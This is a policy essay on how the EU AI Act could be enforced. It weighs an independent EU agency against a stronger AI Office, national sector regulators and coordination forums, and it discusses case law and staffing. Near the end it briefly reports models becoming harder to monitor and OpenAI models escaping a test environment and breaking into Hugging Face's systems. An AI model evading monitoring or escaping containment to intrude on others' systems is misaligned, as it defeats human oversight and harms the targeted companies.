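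The Commission planned to enforce the DMA with 20 full-time posts in 2022, rising to 80 by 2025. In their 2022 report, Monti and de Streel considered this low and wanted enough staff from the first day, when companies raise the most new questions. Britain's competition authority, by comparison, had nearly 50 data analysts and AI experts. The Commission had to analyse 5.2 terabytes of search results for a single case against Google. Monti and de Streel suggested that an annual fee on the platforms could fund some or all of a regulator's work. They also wanted their platform authority to have a "geek" culture rather than a bureaucratic one.

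In November 2025 de Streel and Meyers recommended that the Commission hire more engineers and data scientists and rely less on consultants, who may lose their independence when the same client keeps hiring them. This is good advice for the AI Office whether or not an agency replaces it, and recruitment can start without a new law.

### Whether the EU can create the agency without changing its treaties

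De Streel and Meyers think it can, and they rely on three judgments. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about a European scheme for supplying scrap metal, the Court of Justice allowed the delegation of "clearly defined executive powers" that courts can review. It prohibited delegating discretion so wide that the new body would be making economic policy.

In *ESMA Short Selling* (2014), the United Kingdom challenged a law that let the EU's securities markets agency ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall. The Court upheld the law and accepted that lawmakers can set up such a body under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the harmonisation of national laws for the single market. Simoncini explains in *Eroding Meroni* (2025) that the judgment left agencies some discretion where a task needs expertise and the law sets objective criteria for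 it.

*Banco Popular* arose from the sale of a failing Spanish bank for one euro in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, decided to sell the bank, and the Commission approved the decision within an hour. De Streel and Meyers quote the EU Court of Justice's June 2024 judgment, which said that what matters is whether an agency receives broad discretion or precisely delineated executive powers.

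The result of the case helps them less. The Court treated the agency's plan as a preparatory act that a company can't challenge separately from the Commission's approval, because the technical and discretionary choices in the plan were "inextricably linked". Simoncini sees this as a significant limit on what an agency can decide alone. The Court again treated such a plan as preparatory in the Sberbank appeal, *Case C‑791/23 P* (2025). But in *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025), it confirmed that the agency may decide not to use the EU scheme to rescue or wind up a failing bank. The Single Resolution Board welcomed this power to act without the approval of other EU institutions. An agency can therefore make some final decisions, but declining to use a special procedure is a narrower power than judging which risks an AI model may pose to society.

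The bank supervision model doesn't solve the problem. Monti and de Streel noted in 2022 that Article 127(6) of the same treaty expressly lets governments, acting unanimously, give supervisory tasks to the ECB. The treaty has no similar article for a digital regulator. The new agency might have boards like the ECB's, but its legal position would be closer to that of the Single Resolution Board.

Much of the AI Act would probably pass the Court's test. An agency can determine from evidence whether an image generator marks its output, or whether a company gave an authority false information. It is harder to delegate deciding whether a hiring system is accurate enough, or whether a provider has done enough about a systemic risk. Palumbo's *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* examines the Act's systemic risk rules in light of *Meroni*. I-CONnect's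 *Delegated powers, political choices* explains that managing such risks can mean deciding when a public interest justifies limiting a fundamental right, which is partly a political choice. Bruegel's *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog* also expects legal hurdles to moving AI Act enforcement out of the Commission.

De Streel and Meyers answer that politicians should keep control of high-level trade-offs, while the agency balances aims in individual cases. This division is sensible but addresses only part of the problem. They themselves say the distinction between making policy and implementing it is overstated, and they want laws that set outcomes and leave more to judgement. A series of decisions on what counts as "appropriate" accuracy would gradually become a policy, even if the agency never announced one.

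Lawmakers could narrow the agency's discretion by writing more detailed criteria into the law. Good harmonised standards would also give it firmer benchmarks, so their delay is a problem for the agency as well as for firms. Alternatively, the Commission could approve the agency's most discretionary decisions, as it does for failing banks. This would be easier to defend in court, but it would bring back the political influence the agency is meant to remove. The legal case for an agency is fairly strong if it investigates and fines under detailed rules, but much weaker if it takes over everything the AI Office does.

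### An illustration: one assistant, three countries

A hypothetical large company offers a free assistant throughout the EU, built on its own general-purpose model. The assistant recognises users who are short of money and steers them towards expensive loans. The lenders pay the company for each referral, which it doesn't disclose. People in Belgium, Italy and Poland lose money and complain. The AI Act bans certain systems that exploit a person's economic situation, consumer law prohibits hidden commercial intent, and the GDPR governs the use of the borrowers' data.

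| | Today | Closer coordination | European agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a case | The AI Office acts under the AI Act; national consumer and data protection authorities can open their own cases | The same authorities act, but consult each other first | The agency acts under the AI Act and any other law that lawmakers assign to it |
| Complaints | National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate and wait up to four months for an answer | They also alert the other authorities concerned | National digital regulators handle complaints and alert the agency |
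| Evidence | Legal limits can prevent sharing | Authorities can share confidential documents | The agency's teams work from the same evidence |
| Remedy | Several decisions, which may require different changes | Separate decisions that fit together | One decision for the whole EU under the agency's laws, with national regulators checking compliance |
| Appeal | EU courts for the AI Office's decision, national courts for the others | As today | Board of Appeal, then the EU courts |

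The agency would do little more to centralise enforcement of the AI Act itself, because the Omnibus has already given this kind of case to one EU body. The main gain would be independence from the Commission. Any further benefit to the borrowers would depend on which other laws the agency enforces. De Streel and Monti imagine an agency that enforces the DMA, competition law and consumer law together. If consumer and data protection cases stayed elsewhere, the agency would still need the moderate option's shared evidence and prior consultation, which lawmakers could introduce much sooner.

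A single regulator might also fail to act. If the agency overlooked the loans or had other priorities, the Italian regulator could pass on complaints but might have no power to stop the practice. The present system partly avoids this risk. In the WhatsApp case, Italy acted before the Commission did. Lawmakers could reduce the risk under a single agency by letting national regulators impose urgent interim measures on large firms until the agency decides.

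## Rival proposals for enforcing the Act, and the evidence so far

Most of the alternatives to de Streel and Meyers's agency would be easier to set up, and one of them is already law.

### A stronger AI Office

In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving more cases to its AI Office, including those where one company makes both the model and the product built on it. Lawmakers adopted the proposal, with exceptions, in the Digital Omnibus.

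The best argument for it is practical. An assistant's faults often come from its underlying model, so an office that has examined the model doesn't have to start again with the assistant, and 27 countries don't each have to find people who can do the testing. The Commission also uses these powers itself, which avoids the question of whether EU law allows it to delegate them. Bruegel adds that moving AI Act enforcement elsewhere would deprive the Commission of expertise it needs while its proposals on AI are still changing quickly.

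Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared three ways to organise AI enforcement at EU level: a Commission department, an agency at arm's length, and a combination of the two. A department gives the Commission the most oversight of daily work, which is an advantage only to those who trust the Commission with it. They preferred the combination.

### National authorities that know their sector

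Banking is the best example for those who would leave enforcement to specialised national authorities. Banks have used machine learning for decades, and Novelli and colleagues point out that banking supervisors have tested such models for years, especially since the 2008 financial crisis. A supervisor who knows how lenders use a credit score is well placed to judge whether a scoring system is accurate enough.

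Novelli and colleagues also compared three designs at national level. A new AI agency would attract specialists, but it would take a long time to set up and would be remote from the industries it supervises. An existing authority knows its industry but may neglect the rest of the Act. The third design is a "competence centre" inside an existing authority, where lawyers and computer scientists work together on specific cases. For Germany, they thought either of the last two would be more robust than a new agency, and suggested the banking regulator or the network regulator to host the centre. They expected trouble filling the technical posts.

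The obvious objection is fragmentation. Marcelin cites researchers who fear that the Act's mostly decentralised design will lead to uneven enforcement across the EU.

### A forum for existing regulators

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, wants a forum called the Digital Clearinghouse 2.0. The EDPS (2026) accepts that the DMA's High-Level Group is close to what is needed but, like de Streel and Meyers, finds its focus too narrow. The clearinghouse would cover the whole digital economy. Authorities would use it to align their policies and interpretations of the law, and to tell each other about ongoing enforcement actions.

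*To connect the dots, how about an EU Digital Clearinghouse* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues for a similar body with a paid secretariat and minimal structure. The clearinghouse could adopt recommendations without near unanimity. Small amendments to existing laws would allow bodies such as BEREC, the telecoms regulators' group, to take account of them.

De Streel is closer to this camp than his plans for an agency suggest. In February 2026, he and Monti recommended medium-term initiatives like the clearinghouse and left an independent agency for policymakers to consider later.

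### Other plans for an agency

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) accepts much of de Streel's diagnosis but not his remedy for AI. Bruegel fears that the Commission might go easy on American companies to avoid tariffs, or punish them too hard in the belief that this will make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The Act's rules on systemic risk are open to both abuses because nobody has yet defined these risks well in practice.

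Bruegel recommends an EU enforcement agency only for the DSA, and considers the AI Act currently unsuitable for one. It would model the agency on the EU's securities markets authority and its new anti-money-laundering authority, which is to supervise 40 large financial groups directly. Both can investigate and fine companies.

*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes building an independent enforcer in stages. Kai Zenner works for Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen is a technology analyst. They would start in 2027 with a forum of EU-level bodies, including the AI Board, modelled on Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The EDPS would supply the secretariat, and the Commission would chair the forum without a vote. In the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would turn its Health and Digital Executive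 Agency, which now runs funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency able to fine very large services and providers of general-purpose models. Full independence would follow, according to Euronews.

The plan is attractive because its supporters don't need to win every argument at once. Zenner and Koomen chose the funding agency because nobody has much interest in defending it in its current form. But it is an odd starting point for people worried about political pressure, because an executive agency carries out tasks on the Commission's behalf. The new enforcer could remain close to the institution Zenner and Koomen want to remove from enforcement until the final stage.

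### Simplifying the Act's own bodies

Novelli and colleagues also want to remove redundancies among the AI Office and the three bodies that advise on the Act. Recent events give this proposal some support. The advisory forum held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, when it elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure. Leaders of the forum, the panel and the Board discussed "synergies" at that meeting and again at the Board's meeting two days later, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

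Merging the forum and the panel would still be a mistake. The forum represents stakeholders, while the panel must stay independent of AI providers because it may have to warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. A shared secretariat and joint meetings would save time while keeping the two bodies separate.

### Whether the Commission is independent enough

Bruegel uses a game to explain how a foreign government could influence enforcement. Suppose that enforcing a rule against an American company is worth 2 to the EU and that a trade war would cost it 5. These numbers are invented, but Bruegel also assumes that a trade war costs more than enforcement gains. If American tariffs don't depend on what the EU does, the EU should enforce the rule, because it gets 2 instead of 0 without tariffs and −3 instead of −5 with them. But if Washington credibly threatens to retaliate whenever the EU enforces,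 the EU gets −3 by enforcing and 0 by not enforcing. A Commission that is also responsible for trade will then hold back, while an agency that cares only about enforcement would still enforce the rule.

This explains well why the Commission's several roles matter, but it is a weaker argument for an agency than it looks. If Washington carries out its threat, the EU scores −3, which is worse than if the Commission had given in. Independence helps the EU in this game only if it convinces the Americans that threats are useless.

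The record so far is mixed. Zenner and Koomen cite a press report that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a fine against Google in early 2026 after the competition department had prepared it. They also report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. But the Commission has fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, and in July 2026 it fined Google €890 million (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, thought the same month might prove a turning point for the DSA.

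Bruegel itself found no evidence by March 2026 that the Commission had enforced the DMA, DSA or AI Act incorrectly, though it rightly noted that inaction is hard to detect. Its examples of the Commission yielding to American pressure are a digital tax suspended in 2021 and requirements for cloud services dropped in 2024. Both were policy decisions, in which a political body may legitimately weigh the effect on trade. Neither shows the Commission dropping a case against a company that broke the law.

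Quiet enforcement makes the evidence even harder to assess. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, defended it in January, saying that the Commission had solved many problems "in a very discreet manner" (Euronews, 2026). That may well be true, and de Streel's preference for persuasion would lead one to expect it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission reached a good private settlement or gave in unless it publishes what the company changed.

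Research on other regulators gives moderate support to independence. Among the studies that Bruegel reviews, one found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. Another found that, among competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, formally independent ones had a better reputation for quality. Two more found that the benefit disappears when a regulator is independent in law but the government keeps some control. Lawmakers designing an agency should therefore consider who appoints its board and pays its staff as carefully as whether it sits outside the Commission.

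The question is still open for the AI Act because the Commission has had the power to fine model providers for only four months. The argument for an agency would be much stronger if there were proof that the Commission's leadership had stopped a well-founded case against an AI company for trade reasons. It would be weaker if the Commission imposed a large fine on an American model provider during a trade dispute and the courts upheld it.

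### Whether regulators can coordinate without a new body

Regulators can do a good deal together without an agency. According to the EDPS, Dutch regulators have an early warning system to alert each other when one of them opens an investigation, and they hold joint meetings with companies. British regulators lend each other staff. Zenner and Koomen concede that a forum would be cheap, quick to create and difficult to oppose.

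They object that the Commission already has enough information but lacks the ability to act on it. If so, a forum would add meetings without solving the problem. The WhatsApp case somewhat supports this, because Italy's competition authority and the Commission opened parallel cases about the same conduct even though both belong to the EU's long-established network of competition authorities.

But putting all the enforcers in one institution doesn't guarantee coordination either. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, so two of its teams now deal with OpenAI, one under the DSA and one under the AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who thinks the main remaining gap is institutional. She recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments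 and develop a shared way of rating risks. A European agency would also need this advice if two teams within the Commission do.

The Dutch and British examples show regulators working together, but they don't show whether the public gets better results. It would help to know how often an early warning led one authority to stand aside or join another's case. If warnings regularly had that effect, the case for a large reorganisation would be much weaker. If authorities received the warnings and carried on separately, voluntary cooperation would have failed, and binding duties or an agency would be the sensible next step.

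### Whether central scale outweighs sector knowledge

The national half of the system started late. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, collected laws, drafts and official announcements from public sources between February and July 2025, then took stock on 23 July, shortly before the deadline for naming authorities. The results were poor:

| Progress by 23 July 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
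| Implementing law adopted | 2 (Denmark and Lithuania) |
| Bill before parliament | 4 |
| Law in preparation but not submitted | 13 |
| No public information on a law | 8 |

Twenty-one states had submitted no implementing law, and 13 had not announced their authorities. The first figure slightly understates the delay, because Romania is counted among the four states with a bill even though its bill named no authorities. But the figures may overstate the delay in another respect, because Pinto relied on public documents and partly on machine translation, and could not see confidential talks between ministries. Cyprus had published no bill but had already named its authorities and was among the first to notify the Commission.

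The newest count is limited to whether states have given the Commission a single point of contact, as each must. Marcelin found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Comparing this count with the earlier one can't show a trend, since a state may have a law without appearing on the list.

Pinto also found 14 national plans detailed enough to compare, two of them unofficial. Nine provided for a single notifying authority, but the number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13 per country. Most states gave the work to existing bodies, as advocates of sector knowledge would want. But dividing the work among existing bodies can be slow, and in France the government reportedly took months to decide which authority would get which powers.

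Data protection offers another reason for caution about national enforcement. Zenner and Koomen report that in 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. The number of fines is a crude measure, because countries differ in size and a regulator that settles problems early will issue fewer. Still, the differences are so large that people probably don't get similar protection in every country.

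There is also some evidence for larger regulators, as the study of competition authorities that Bruegel cites found that the larger ones tended to do better work. But competition authorities apply broadly the same methods to every industry, and a body that supervises surgical robots, exam scoring and credit decisions may not be able to do the same.

The evidence supports central supervision of general-purpose models more than of everything else. A model is much the same product in Lisbon and in Helsinki, and few national authorities could afford to test it. For high-risk systems, a useful test would be to have both kinds of supervisor examine the same product. For example, the AI Office and a bank supervisor could each assess a credit-scoring system without seeing the other's findings. If the bank supervisor caught serious errors that the AI Office missed, sector knowledge should take priority.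 If the AI Office found as much in less time, the argument for centralising would be strong. Enforcement of the high-risk duties cannot provide this evidence before December 2027, when the first of them begin.

### Whether the shortage is one of structure or of staff

The AI Office has far fewer staff than its new powers require. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in late July. According to Uuk, the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit by the end of September. These figures leave out the AI Office's other units, but they cover the work that matters most for dangerous models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030.

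The office has nonetheless been active since its powers over model providers began on 2 August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels are especially useful to a small team, which can't search the whole market for breaches.

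In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, as well as about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter to EU leaders that month, three civil society groups and others urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

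Axel Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, had already criticized the Commission after a series of hacking incidents involving AI. According to Uuk, he said that its working methods were too slow for the technology and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted. Voss employs Zenner, so his criticism is not entirely independent of the plan for a Digital Enforcement Agency. The New York Times also found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

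In the most serious of those incidents, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the AI Office could intervene. Lawmakers would have to clarify this in the Act itself, since neither more staff nor a new agency would resolve it.

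Otherwise, the early record suggests that staffing is a more urgent problem than structure. The office already has the legal power to demand access to a model and test it, but it needs people who can do so. Hiring more people would also help a future agency, which could take over the trained staff. This judgement could prove wrong. If the office had 160 people, had finished its evaluations and still only sent letters to companies that had plainly broken the rules, the structure would be at fault, and de Streel and Meyers would have a much better case for moving enforcement out of the Commission.
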